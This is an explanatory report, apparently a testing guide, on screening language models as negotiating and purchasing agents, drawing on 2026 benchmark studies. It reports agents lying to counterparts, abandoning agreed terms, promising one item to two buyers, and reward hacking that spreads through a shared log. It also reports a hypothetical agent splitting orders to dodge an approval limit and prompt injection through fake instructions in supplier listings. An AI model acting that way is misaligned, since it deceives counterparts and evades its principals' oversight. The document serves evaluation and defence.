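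Model judges are also better at obvious cases. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) tests whether models keep to a specified role. When GPT-5-mini judged an agent that operates websites, the judge agreed with people on 95.3% of ratings for clear breaches but 78.7% for any deviation. People agreed with one another about as often as they agreed with the judge, so part of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the question. A screen should set a pass mark only for clear breaches and have a person review the milder ones.

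### A partial replication

No published study appears to have repeated the commercial test with 2026's leading models. The closest later work, *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), had GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus play people seeking advice and the people answering them. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pairing. GPT-4o-mini did worst in the advice-seeker's role.

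The rate fell to zero in all nine pairings when Luo and Laban changed how the software presented the conversation. A chat model's input normally puts its own earlier messages under one label and the other side's under another. If both agents receive the same transcript with the same labels, at least one of them receives its own words under the wrong label. Luo and Laban recorded who had said what and relabelled the transcript for each agent before every turn, so that "self" and "partner" were always correct.

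A developer who finds echoing should first check the message labels, because wrong labels are a software bug and not a property of the candidate model. Wrong labels probably don't explain the Salesforce results. Salesforce's reminder code found the agent's own last message by its label, so the labels seem to have been right. The two studies also differ in their models and tasks. In Salesforce's own medical consultations, where one side also gives advice, most models didn't echo at all.

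The replication also showed that a judge model can report echoing that isn't there. After the fix, Luo and Laban's judge still flagged 3% to 24% of conversations, but the annotators found no echoing in any of them. Salesforce reported echoing at similar rates for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. It used a different judge, so the false-alarm rates don't apply directly to its results, but a model with a reported rate of 5% may never echo at all.

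### Strategy that changes while the wording doesn't

All of these conversations started fresh, but a deployed purchasing agent deals with the same suppliers repeatedly and may keep notes between purchases. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) studied repeated bargaining, though over computer time instead of goods. Five coding agents each had to rebuild a program before a deadline, and all five needed the same machine. In each round they bid credits for a slot, could message one another privately, and then voted on the order. A run lasted up to four tasks, and the agents kept their memory from one task to the next.

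Favours and standing agreements between agents were common early in the run but gave way to bidding wars. Between the first and last quarters of a run, the median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits for the model GLM-5.3 and from 300 to 875 for Kimi-K3. In the first task, GLM-5.3 agents close to their deadline bid 101 credits on average, compared with 46 for those with time to spare. By the third task, the agents close to their deadline were bidding less, at 70 credits compared with 225.

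Kumar and colleagues also measured the wording of the agents' private reasoning. The similarity of its words and three-word phrases stayed high and flat throughout, so a drift detector that compares texts would have found no change. For example, "I can offer 84, given our volume" and "I can offer 96, given our volume" share six of seven words, but the second offer costs the buyer 12 more.

Some of this change was probably sensible learning. After each task the agents wrote a report on their mistakes, which encouraged them to drop whatever hadn't worked. The direction of the change also varied between models. Only a change that departs from the principal's instructions counts as drift.

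The agents' own agreements led to a clearer departure. Some agents gave up a better slot to keep an earlier promise to a rival, and one wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". A purchasing agent with the same habit might pay a supplier 94 instead of 88 because the supplier had given it a discount in March. That could be good for supplier relations, but a principal who asked for the lowest price hasn't agreed to it.

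This behaviour depended on both memory and the model. GLM-5.3 traded favours in 18% of rounds and formed coalitions in 27% when it kept its memory between rounds, but did neither when its memory lasted only one round. Claude Opus 5 traded favours in 19% of rounds, while the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna never did. A screen that clears the agent's memory after every negotiation can't detect such arrangements.

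### Agreements that the agent doesn't carry out

An agent can also agree to terms in conversation and then not follow them. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents share a stock of materials over four rounds. Each agent had private projects that needed different mixtures. The two exchanged up to five messages each and then placed their orders separately. If their combined orders for any material exceeded the supply, both got nothing. For example, if two agents agree to take three of the six units of gold each and one then orders four, neither gets anything that round.

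In 720 games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, 15.7% of rounds were void. A judge model found an abandoned agreement in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of the void ones. About three-fifths of the abandoned agreements therefore occurred in rounds where the orders still fitted the supply, so a tester who looked only for void rounds would have missed them.

Yao and colleagues read some of the transcripts and found two patterns. In one, which they call proposer amnesia, the agent that suggested a split recalculates its order from scratch without mentioning the split in its private reasoning. In the other, the agent proposes a plan, the partner accepts, and the agent then notices a more rewarding order and places that instead. Unlike the first pattern, which looks like forgetting, the second could be deliberate. The researchers leave the task of separating communication failures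 from rational cheating to future work.

When each agent could see the other's projects from the start, the share of rounds in which the judge found a misunderstanding fell from 37.5% to 1.0% in the one pairing tested, but abandoned agreements barely fell, from 14.8% to 13.8%. The judge's labels are only moderately reliable, since the researchers checked them on just 40 rounds and agreement was often modest.

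A commercial screen doesn't need the judge here. If the agent agrees by message to buy 40 units at 88 and then submits an order for 60 at 90, a short program can detect the mismatch. The tester only needs to have both sides restate the final terms in a fixed format before the agent submits the order.

### Building a drift test

A drift test for a purchasing agent needs conversations long enough for slips to occur. At least some should allow each side 12 or more turns, use a counterpart that holds out past turn 10, and continue for a few messages after the confirmation. The agent should run in its production set-up, including the transcript format, because a labelling fault alone can produce echoing.

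It also needs a series of purchases from the same supplier. Suppose the agent makes five in a row with its memory kept, and the tester then reruns the fifth with the memory cleared and everything else unchanged. If the agent pays 94 with its memory and 88 without it, the history may have cost the principal 6. The tester has to repeat both versions to allow for chance, as with the copied negotiations in the previous section. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), which deals with agents whose underlying model changes, counts a difference as drift only if it exceeds the variation between identical runs.

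According to the same work, checking what an agent says about its commitments can miss a change in what it does. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) applies this point to negotiation, where an agent can keep all of its principal's secrets and still give way on price under an ultimatum or a false deadline. The judge model can check the messages for changes of role, but software should check the decisions. For each purchase, it should compare the price with the principal's limit and with the price the agent got in the first purchase, and compare the order with the agreed terms.

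One of the later purchases should include pressure of this kind. The supplier could claim, contrary to the records, that it gave the agent a discount last time and expects one in return. An agent that pays the extra 6 has failed, even if it is polite and stays in role throughout.

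## Narrowing 326 models to 13

Long conversations and repeated purchases are too expensive to run on hundreds of candidates, so testers first need quicker ways to eliminate most of them. Chris Zhu, Sasha Cui and colleagues built the clearest published example for *PieArena*, whose scenarios come from business-school negotiation courses. They began with all 326 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models through one interface, and used three tests to cut the list to 20.

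| Test | What a model had to do | Models left |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | Answer without frequent errors, empty replies or timeouts | 232 |
| Site Purchase | End all six negotiations without a deal, because no acceptable deal existed | 149 |
| SnyderMed | Reach a valid deal in all six negotiations over a job offer | 20 |

In Site Purchase, the buyer wants to use a site however it likes, while the seller will sell only if the current use continues. Their price limits overlap, so a model that checks only the price will treat a deal as possible. In SnyderMed, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate salary, bonuses, start date, location, assignment and benefits. Both sides had to submit identical terms that respected the hard limits, such as a cap on bonuses, and both had to do better than their outside options. Each model played both sides in these two tests, and a single failure in six runs eliminated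 it.

To get from 20 models to 13, the researchers dropped those that were too slow, were no longer available, refused to negotiate or lost their role in longer runs, and kept one from each group of near-identical variants. These criteria didn't test bargaining skill. The researchers then added newer models that came out during the study. The final list doesn't mark the additions, so some of the 13 may never have gone through the filter.

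Of the two negotiation tests, Site Purchase screens out models that agree to anything, and SnyderMed screens out those that can't close a deal. But a model also passes Site Purchase if the talks deadlock, so a tester copying this filter should record whether either side explicitly ended them.

### Why the cheap tests come first

The basic reliability test has to come first, because a model that returns nothing never makes a bad deal and so would get full marks on Site Purchase.

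The other reason is the number of negotiations required. In the final comparison, every model negotiated with every other model in both roles. With 13 models, that makes 13 × 12 = 156 pairings, and running each pairing six times in three scenarios took 2,808 negotiations. The same comparison with all 326 models would have taken about 1.9 million. Site Purchase and SnyderMed together needed at most 2,286, because each model negotiated only with itself.

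Running SnyderMed before Site Purchase might have been cheaper, because SnyderMed eliminated 87% of the models that took it, compared with 36% for Site Purchase. The cheaper order starts with the test that costs less per model eliminated. If the elimination rates would be the same in either order, starting with Site Purchase saves money only when a SnyderMed negotiation costs more than about 2.4 times as much as a Site Purchase one (0.87 / 0.36). That is plausible, because the job offer in SnyderMed has many more terms to discuss than the single price in Site Purchase.

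Requiring six successes out of six can also pass unreliable models and fail good ones. A model that makes a bad deal 10% of the time still has a 53% chance of passing Site Purchase. Zhu and colleagues later ran SnyderMed 20 times with each of the 13 finalists, and only Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash reached agreement every time. The finalists averaged 92%, and a model with that success rate has only about a 60% chance of succeeding six times in a row. Some of the 129 models that SnyderMed eliminated may therefore have been as good as the finalists, which is a reason to set pass marks that allow for chance.

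### What two copies of a model can hide

In self-play, a candidate model faces only the kinds of pressure it uses. If it never sets a false deadline as a seller, self-play can't show whether it would give in to one as a buyer. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) therefore has every model play every other in both roles, which shows which models push their opponents into deals worse than walking away.

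Self-play also measures only how much value two copies of a model create together, not how well the model does against other opponents, so a tester who relies on it could reject one of the best models. On SnyderMed, pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80% of the largest possible joint surplus, compared with 87% for 23 pairs of business students. But in Hire Talent, another job-offer case, the same model ranked first of the 13 against other models, although its lead over the next few was within the margin of error.

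Gemini-2.5-Flash reached a deal with a copy of itself in all 20 SnyderMed runs, but in only 81% of its multi-issue negotiations with other models. The scenarios also differed, so the change of opponent may not explain the whole drop.

The gap can be much larger in other games. In Werewolf, a hidden minority tries to eliminate the other players without being identified. In *SocialGym* (2026), GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as a werewolf against other models but only 37% against its own copies, perhaps because the copies were better at spotting it.

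Self-play may be a better guide when all the players want the same thing. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested models on Hanabi, a card game in which the whole team shares one score. In teams made up of copies of one model, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored between the two. This evidence is preliminary, and a buyer and a seller don't share a score.

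### How the finalists did against one another

The table shows cross-play results for ten of the 13 finalists. Each model played 432 negotiations across three scenarios: a job offer, a patent-style licence with a bonus for regulatory approval, and haggling over a contractor's price. All the models now have successors.

| Model | Deals closed (%) | Deals no worse than its outside option (%) | Valid final output (%) | Own payoff calculated correctly (%) | Lies per message |
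|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 96.5 | 100 | 99.8 | 80.0 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 96.1 | 100 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 0.23 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 95.8 | 100 | 98.8 | 94.6 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.8 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 5.4 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.4 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.2 | 100 | 61.9 | 80.0 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.5 | 100 | 68.3 | 83.0 | 0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 93.3 | 98.0 | 100 | 15.3 | 0.16 |
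| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 84.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 12.0 | 0.19 |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 78.9 | 95.0 | 78.1 | 44.8 | 0.23 |

The filter required perfect results on agreement and outside options, yet the selected models' deal rates ranged from 78.9% to 96.5%. ERNIE-4.5 would have been better off walking away from about 17 of its 341 deals.

The four models with the worst arithmetic were also the only ones to score below 99% on respecting their outside options. That suggests a quick extra test, in which the tester gives the model a finished contract and asks what the contract is worth to the model's side. Zhu and colleagues found no link between accuracy and the share of the surplus a model took, but they calculated this only from deals that left both sides better off, which excludes the deals where an arithmetic error does the most harm.

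The two Claude models often produced the right terms but added an explanation beside them, usually in the final round. The researchers' software repaired this invalid output, so the models still closed about 94% of their negotiations. A firm without such a repair step could lose about a third of those deals. Opus produced valid output in 94% of the single-price negotiations but only 55% of the multi-issue ones, and Sonnet did so in 86% and 50%. Checking only that the model responds to calls would have missed these failures.

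### How often they lied

A GPT-5 judge counted lies by comparing each side's messages with both sides' private instructions. Lies included invented facts, such as approval from a boss who doesn't exist, and false statements about the model's own limits or the rules, but not vague remarks like "budget is tight". Grok-4, which isn't in the table, averaged 0.11 lies per message, compared with 0.40 for Gemini-3-Pro.

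The type of negotiation made a large difference. Sonnet's rate rose from 0.23 in multi-issue negotiations to 0.50 in price-only ones, and o4-mini-high's rose from 0.06 to 0.47. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over price leaves more room for claims that nobody can check, such as a rival quote. But Gemini-3-Pro's rate fell from 0.48 to 0.24, so a tester can't assume that one type of negotiation is always the worst case.

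Small gaps in the table mean little, because lie counts depend partly on who does the counting. When two people counted the lies in 96 transcripts, their counts had a correlation of 0.64 with each other, and the judge's counts had a correlation of 0.76 with their average. GPT judges found about 0.06 more lies per message in GPT models' transcripts than other judges did, after adjusting for how strict each judge usually is.

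Models that lied more got slightly better results. In multi-issue deals, a model that told 0.58 more lies per message than its counterpart, a typical gap, took about 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus. Another judge scored reputation on qualities such as integrity and reliability, and a model with a typical advantage in reputation took about 1.8 points less. Ranking models only by price may therefore favour the ones that suppliers would rather not deal with again. A principal who cares about this should set a separate limit on lies. Bluffing can also backfire, as when Claude Sonnet 5 lost a sale by falsely saying that a profitable offer was below its cost.

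### Adding a planner

Developers often try to improve an agent by adding steps around the model, known as scaffolding. Zhu and colleagues added two private steps before each message, in which the model first summarised the offers so far and guessed the other side's priorities, then planned its next move. When they reran SnyderMed in self-play, six of the 13 models created significantly more joint surplus, while the strongest models' results barely changed.

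Those averages include only the negotiations that ended in a deal. Counting each failure as zero changes the picture.

| Model | Deals in 20 runs, without and with planning | Joint surplus in completed deals (% of maximum) | Joint surplus over all 20 runs (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 → 20 | 80 → 90 | 76 → 90 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 18 → 18 | 84 → 93 | 76 → 84 |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 16 → 16 | 81 → 89 | 65 → 71 |
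| GPT-4.1 | 18 → 16 | 81 → 90 | 72 → 72 |
| Grok-3 | 19 → 15 | 85 → 96 | 81 → 72 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 20 → 12 | 75 → 86 | 75 → 52 |

Three of the six models still do better, but GPT-4.1's gain disappears, and Grok-3 and Gemini-2.5-Flash do worse. Grok-3's four lost deals could be due to chance, but Gemini-2.5-Flash's eight are unlikely to be. Without planning, Gemini-2.5-Flash was one of two models with a perfect record on this case. If it succeeded 60% of the time, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing the six-run filter.

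Planning had other side effects in cross-play. The share of multi-issue deals in which Sonnet calculated its own payoff correctly fell from 80% to 57%, and Grok-3-Mini's share fell from 81% to 63%. GPT-4.1 respected its outside option in 90% of its multi-issue deals, down from 97%, and its lie rate across all scenarios rose from 0.33 to 0.46. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the extra text gives weaker models too much to keep track of. But both Claude models produced valid output more often with planning, and Opus lied less.

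A developer should test each added step separately. In self-play, the summary step alone significantly helped Sonnet, but the summary and plan together didn't. Ordinary software can also calculate the payoffs, so the model doesn't have to do it while planning.

### A pass for one task and one set-up

A model that passes one screen may fail another with similar requirements. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) screened models for four social simulations, none of which involved commerce. In each case, the model had to follow the simulation's rules, and the outcome under study had to be able to rise or fall.

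| Simulation | Models admitted |
|---|---|
| Households deciding whether to leave a neighbourhood | 4 of 12 |
| Contributions to a shared fund, with punishment | 4 of 7 |
| Group discussion of an opinion | 3 of 7 |
| Contributions in groups that keep changing | 4 of 7 |

The researchers admitted a different set of models to each of the four simulations, and only DeepSeek V4 Flash qualified for all of them. It had an advantage in the neighbourhood simulation because the researchers had used it to choose that simulation's settings. They name only the models they admitted, and the candidates may have differed between simulations, so a model missing from one set didn't necessarily fail there.

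The instructions could matter as much as the model. When DeepSeek's simulated households could choose as many actions as they liked, they mostly chatted and did chores. A decision to move appeared in only one of six runs, compared with all six when they had to pick one action. The screen required an average of about seven departures per run, so the same model would probably have failed if its households had been free to choose several actions.

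The position of a sentence in the prompt also affected contributions. In the shared-fund game, Liu and colleagues told participants to put in about what they expected from the others. This instruction raised the share of decisions to contribute by 12 percentage points when it came at the end of the prompt, but by only about four when it came near the beginning. An instruction to take whichever option left the most credits cut that share by about 79 points in either position. Likewise, a purchasing agent's instruction to "keep good relations with suppliers" may need more retesting after an edit than "choose the lowest price".

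The task also affects a model's results when the counterpart is human. In 68 negotiations with trained business students over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus. In 40 negotiations over a job offer, it took 46%, which wasn't significantly different from the students' share. A firm that tested it only on price would overestimate how well it would negotiate a contract with many terms.

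The record of a pass should therefore include the exact model version, the full prompt, the reasoning setting, any planning steps or output repair, the model's role, the type of negotiation and the counterpart. When one of these changes, the developer can rerun the tests it is likely to affect. For example, a developer who removes the repair step needs to check again that the model produces valid output on the longest contracts, and one who adds a planner needs to retest deals, arithmetic and outside options.

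## Marketplaces with many agents

A seller's agent has one tablet to sell and a minimum price of $20. It agrees on $27 with one buyer and then accepts $30 from another. Separate two-party tests would score both as good deals, with gains of $7 and $10. But the agent has only one tablet, so it must break one of the agreements and can gain at most $10.

Each conversation is faultless on its own. The mistake is agreeing to both deals, which can't happen in a test with only one buyer. A purchasing agent can make the reverse mistake by accepting two suppliers' offers for something the firm needs only once. Two-party tests also can't show whether an agent compares rival quotes or copies other agents' bad behaviour.

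### A second-hand market with 100 agents

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace like Craigslist, where people sell used goods to one another. Each of 100 agents starts with a few items from real eBay listings, something to shop for, and price limits for buying and selling. The agents search, send messages, make offers, arrange deliveries and rate one another. The researchers ran three such markets for 30 simulated days, using a single model for all the agents in each.

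They then saved the three markets and made copies. In each copy, a candidate model took over the same 20 agents, with their goods and histories, while the other 80 kept the original model. The copies ran for seven more days at one of three levels:

- At the first level, the agents had ordinary instructions, which told them to list only what they owned and describe it truthfully.
- At the second, they also had to complete three sales within five days and two purchases within three.
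- At the third, extra instructions told them to extract money from other traders, for example by selling things they didn't have.

Wang and colleagues looked for six kinds of failure in 45 runs, one for each combination of five candidate models, three markets and three levels. The table adds up the five models' attempts at the first two levels.

| Failure | Example | Attempts with ordinary instructions | Attempts with deadlines |
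|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated condition | Listing a "good" phone as "like new" | 9 | 6 |
| Item not owned | Listing a phone the seller doesn't have | 34 | 31 |
| Double promise | Committing one phone to two buyers | 71 | 107 |
| Early confirmation | Confirming a sale before the delivery date | 188 | 202 |
| Privacy or payment breach | Giving out a phone number, or asking for payment outside the platform | 1,011 | 884 |
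| False reputation claim | Claiming 200 five-star reviews on a profile with none | 26 | 40 |

Software finds most of the first three by comparing the agents' actions with records of who owns each item, what condition it is in and who has a claim on it. A GPT-5 judge reads the messages for most of the rest, and people agreed with it on 188 of 200 sampled judgments. The scoring also records how far each failure got. A false "like new" listing counts as attempted when the agent submits it, but as carried through only if the item sells. A screen needs both counts, because an attempt that one platform blocks might succeed on another.

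### What the deadlines did

With deadlines, the number of deals involving the tested agents rose 32%, from 1,457 to 1,921. Double promises rose 51%, and all five models attempted more of them. The extra deals explain only part of this increase, because attempts also rose from 7.8 to 9.9 per 100 deals in which a tested agent was the seller. Most other failures grew more slowly than the number of deals, and privacy and payment breaches fell. The deadlines therefore led the agents to promise more than they had, but didn't make them careless in general.

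The tested agents also met this failure as buyers. Under deadlines, they completed 879 purchases, and in 170 of them (19.3%) the seller had committed one of the first three failures in the table. In 161 of those 170, the seller had also promised the item to another buyer. Under ordinary instructions, sellers had committed one of the three failures in 72 of 532 purchases (13.5%). The evidence for this rise is weaker than for the rise in attempts. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance after Wang and colleagues correct for eight comparisons (p = 0.060), and it didn't occur in the market where GPT-5.5 ran the other agents. Each combination of model, market and level also ran only once.

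These counts exclude purchases where a proper inspection would have revealed a missing or misdescribed item. At most two of the 170 buyers therefore ended up with such an item, and those who lost out were mainly the other buyers. A tester who followed a single purchase from first offer to delivery would usually have found nothing wrong.

One GPT-5.5 seller promised its only tablet to one buyer for $27 and offered it to a second buyer as a backup. The second buyer accepted. In its reasoning, the seller described "a potential double sale situation which is problematic", but it still confirmed both sales. Sellers could see the deals they had already accepted, but nothing marked an item as taken. The researchers deliberately left out automatic reservations because private sellers often arrange deals by message.

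A firm can add reservations to its own software, so that accepting one offer blocks a second acceptance for the same item or order. The software can't block promises made in messages, so the firm then needs to test the candidate model mainly for those. A small test is enough. After the agent accepts one supplier's offer, a scripted rival offers a price 5% lower. The tester checks whether the agent promises the order to the rival without first cancelling the original deal, then repeats the test with a deadline in the prompt.

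Models with similar results at the first level can differ widely at the third. Under ordinary instructions, 13.9% of GPT-5.4's sales and 13.1% of GPT-5.5's went through despite a missing or overstated item. When the models were told to exploit other traders, the shares rose to 55.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.2% for GPT-5.5. A firm can use the third-level result to judge how easily a dishonest employee could misuse the agent. The result is weak evidence of how gullible the buyers were, because the inspection tool showed them a value stored with the listing and not the item's true condition.

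### The first offer to arrive

Having several suppliers helps a buyer only if its agent compares them. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, customers' agents ordered from restaurants and hired contractors in a simulated market. When three offers arrived one after another, the agents took the first 60% to 100% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first. The lowest rate was GPT-4.1's when hiring contractors, where it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

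Bansal and colleagues conclude that agents that take the first offer would reward businesses for answering quickly instead of offering better terms. But their related test of search-result order used three identical businesses, and if the offers were also identical, the customer lost nothing when the agent took the first. A tester can check whether a candidate model would pass up a better offer by making the second one 10% cheaper. If the agent pays before the second offer arrives, the firm's software can hold back payment until a set number of quotes are in or a time limit has passed.

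Another of their experiments suggests that the habit does cost money. They increased the number of search results from three to 100 and measured how much customers gained, net of the price they paid. The gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. The researchers suspect that the longer lists included more unsuitable businesses, whose early offers the agents then accepted. These models are all old, but a firm should still test a candidate model with as many suppliers as the model will face in use.

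A seller with rivals can also try to take their customers. Some businesses put false awards, warnings about competitors or fake system instructions in their descriptions. The fake instructions often diverted every payment from GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to the business that used them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. A test with one honest supplier would not reveal this difference.

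### A year of buying

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models ¥100,000 each and a simulated year to run up to four online shops. The models bought their stock from 576 suppliers, 152 of them fraudulent. The suppliers are scripted, and their design is based on TERMS-Bench. Each model played the year five times.

One supplier, whose hidden minimum was ¥101.27, quoted ¥149.81 for an item with a market price of ¥199.75. Accepting the quote would capture 51% of the range between the market price and the minimum, and bargaining down to ¥120 would capture 81%. Across all the suppliers, accepting the first quote scores about 0.50. The models' average scores ranged from 0.596 (Kimi K2.6) to 0.811 (Claude Opus 4.7), so bargaining added only 0.10 to 0.31. A screen that uses this kind of score should subtract the score an agent would get by accepting every first quote.

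Only 73 of the 12,060 concluded negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal. This count excludes the 10.9% of sessions that a model opened mid-year and never resumed. Counting those as failures would cut the success rate from 99.4% to about 89%. Such talks would have counted as deadlocks in the haggling experiment when they reached its round limit, but in a year-long market they lapse.

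Some of those lapses may have been sensible, because an agent can also avoid a fraudulent supplier by dropping the conversation. The models approached fraudulent suppliers at similar rates, but Claude Opus 4.7 placed orders after 4.0% of those approaches and GPT-5.6 Sol after 31.7%. The tester should therefore check which suppliers a model dropped and whether it still needed the goods.

Over the year, most models also got worse at buying the same item from the same honest supplier. Fan and colleagues measured overpayment against the lowest price a model had already paid that supplier for the item. A buyer that pays ¥84, then ¥88, then ¥92 overpays by ¥4 and then ¥8, while one that pays those prices in reverse order doesn't overpay at all. They compared each model's overpayment with what it would have been if the same prices had come in random order. Sixteen of the 18 models overpaid by more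 than that, and only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash overpaid by less.

The overpayment could be drift of the kind found in other repeated dealings, or the models may have lost track of the prices. The software deleted old conversations once they grew too long, and the models made little use of the notes they could keep. A developer can test the second explanation by adding the best past price to the prompt before each repeat order. If the overpayment disappears, a price record would help the agent more than a better model would.

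Bargaining well did not guarantee a strong financial result for the year. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with the most money, ¥1.43 million, although it scored only 0.672 for bargaining and sent 18% of its spending to fraudulent suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7, the best bargainer, finished with ¥259,000. An agent that gets a fair price on every order can still spend more cash than the firm has. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, two of them on day 17, before any money from sales had arrived.

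Pricing and stock choices also affected these totals, so a firm that needs only a purchasing agent should give more weight to the bargaining and fraud results. Even those results aren't strictly comparable across models, because each model chose its own products and suppliers, and the bargaining score ignores order size.

### Real goods, among colleagues

Project Deal, the week-long market among 69 Anthropic employees, used real goods. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then traded with a budget of $100 each, without checking back with them. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items, and one agent bought an employee the same model of snowboard he already owned.

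Four versions of the market ran in parallel with the same people and belongings. Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two versions, while in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Both differences are large relative to the median price of $12. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each.

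Some of the difference depended on having several buyers. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40, and a buyer negotiated it down to $35. With only one buyer, Opus's higher asking price might have brought in less or led to no sale.

The participants rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, and they also ranked their overall results from the four markets. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. That may be right, but with only 28 people, the true share preferring Opus could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%, so the result doesn't rule out that many people would notice.

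Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its prices or its chance of selling, but in the supply-contract study, changing the patience figures in the prompt moved the buyer's share by 30 percentage points. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the patience figures changed what each side stood to gain by waiting, while "negotiate hard" was only an instruction about manner.

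A pilot like this can show that agents are able to find partners, agree on prices and arrange exchanges that people then carry out. Because models were assigned at random, it is also good evidence that Opus outperformed Haiku for these people and goods. It can't show how often such agents fail. A failure that happens once in 200 deals has about a 39% chance of not appearing in 186. The participants were also volunteers who would see one another at work, every agent was a Claude model, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market adversarial, so a firm buying from strangers needs evidence from harsher conditions.

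### Cheating that spreads

Agents that work for the same firm may share a log of completed work, and a bad example in it can spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test. Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of those working alone broke the rule, compared with 94% of those who saw in a shared record that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

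Cheating spread even when a reviewer rejected it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and two after a second.

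Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The setting also made copying unusually tempting because honest work always failed and the shared record contained a method that passed, whereas a purchasing agent can usually finish its task honestly. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents also cheated without a planted example. In teams told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. How often a first cheat arises among deployed agents is still unknown.

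The same thing could happen with spending rules. Suppose orders above $10,000 need a manager's approval, and one agent splits a $12,000 purchase into two orders of $6,000. The software accepts both, and they appear in a log that the other agents read. We can't tell from Vaid's experiments whether those agents would copy the trick, but a tester can find out by adding the split orders to the log in half of the runs. If the trick spreads, the firm should remove such orders from the log as well as reject them.

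### One agent each, or one for everybody

Agents that follow the rules can still leave a group worse off. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for software releases, or a group order or booking. The single agent usually did better in all four settings.

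The group orders are closest to purchasing. For example, several people share a food order with a spending cap, and one of them wants only a side dish. The single agent honoured such requests about twice as often as the team. Somebody almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order (94% to 99% of the time), but it arrived in time in only 47% to 67% of cases.

The researchers then reran the failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Claude Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 45% when the researchers reran the cases unchanged. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. Letting only one agent check out made almost no difference. A firm can build the message-reading rule into its purchasing software.

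With the shared computing budget, many agents never acted. In teams of four, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents acted, but in teams of 16 only 10% did. Copies of the same model can also all choose the same option. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to divide their requests between two services. Groups left less capacity unused when each agent received its own random number than when all nine received the same one. Purchasing agents built on one model might likewise all choose the same supplier.

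Separate agents don't always do worse than a single agent. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5's team from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. When the single agent did better, this was partly because it had every user's request in one place.

Three departments of one firm can share an agent, unlike a buyer and its supplier. If the firm gives each department a separate agent, it should test the three agents together on one budget. Each agent might place a sensible order for $40,000 and pass when tested alone, but the three orders together would exceed a budget of $100,000.

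## When the deployed agent behaves differently from the tested one

Suppose a purchasing agent passes every test described so far. The firm then shortens the prompt, has a manager approve each deal, and connects the agent with suppliers willing to cheat it. Two months later, the provider updates the model. The firm still thinks of the agent as the one that passed, although its instructions, the people around it and the model itself have all changed.

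### A job described in one vague sentence

Small firms often give an agent a one-line job description and don't write down the rules that someone at the firm knows. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, whose agent had to email quarterly results to clients. The agent was allowed to email only current clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. Of the 415 people in the contact database, 14 qualified.

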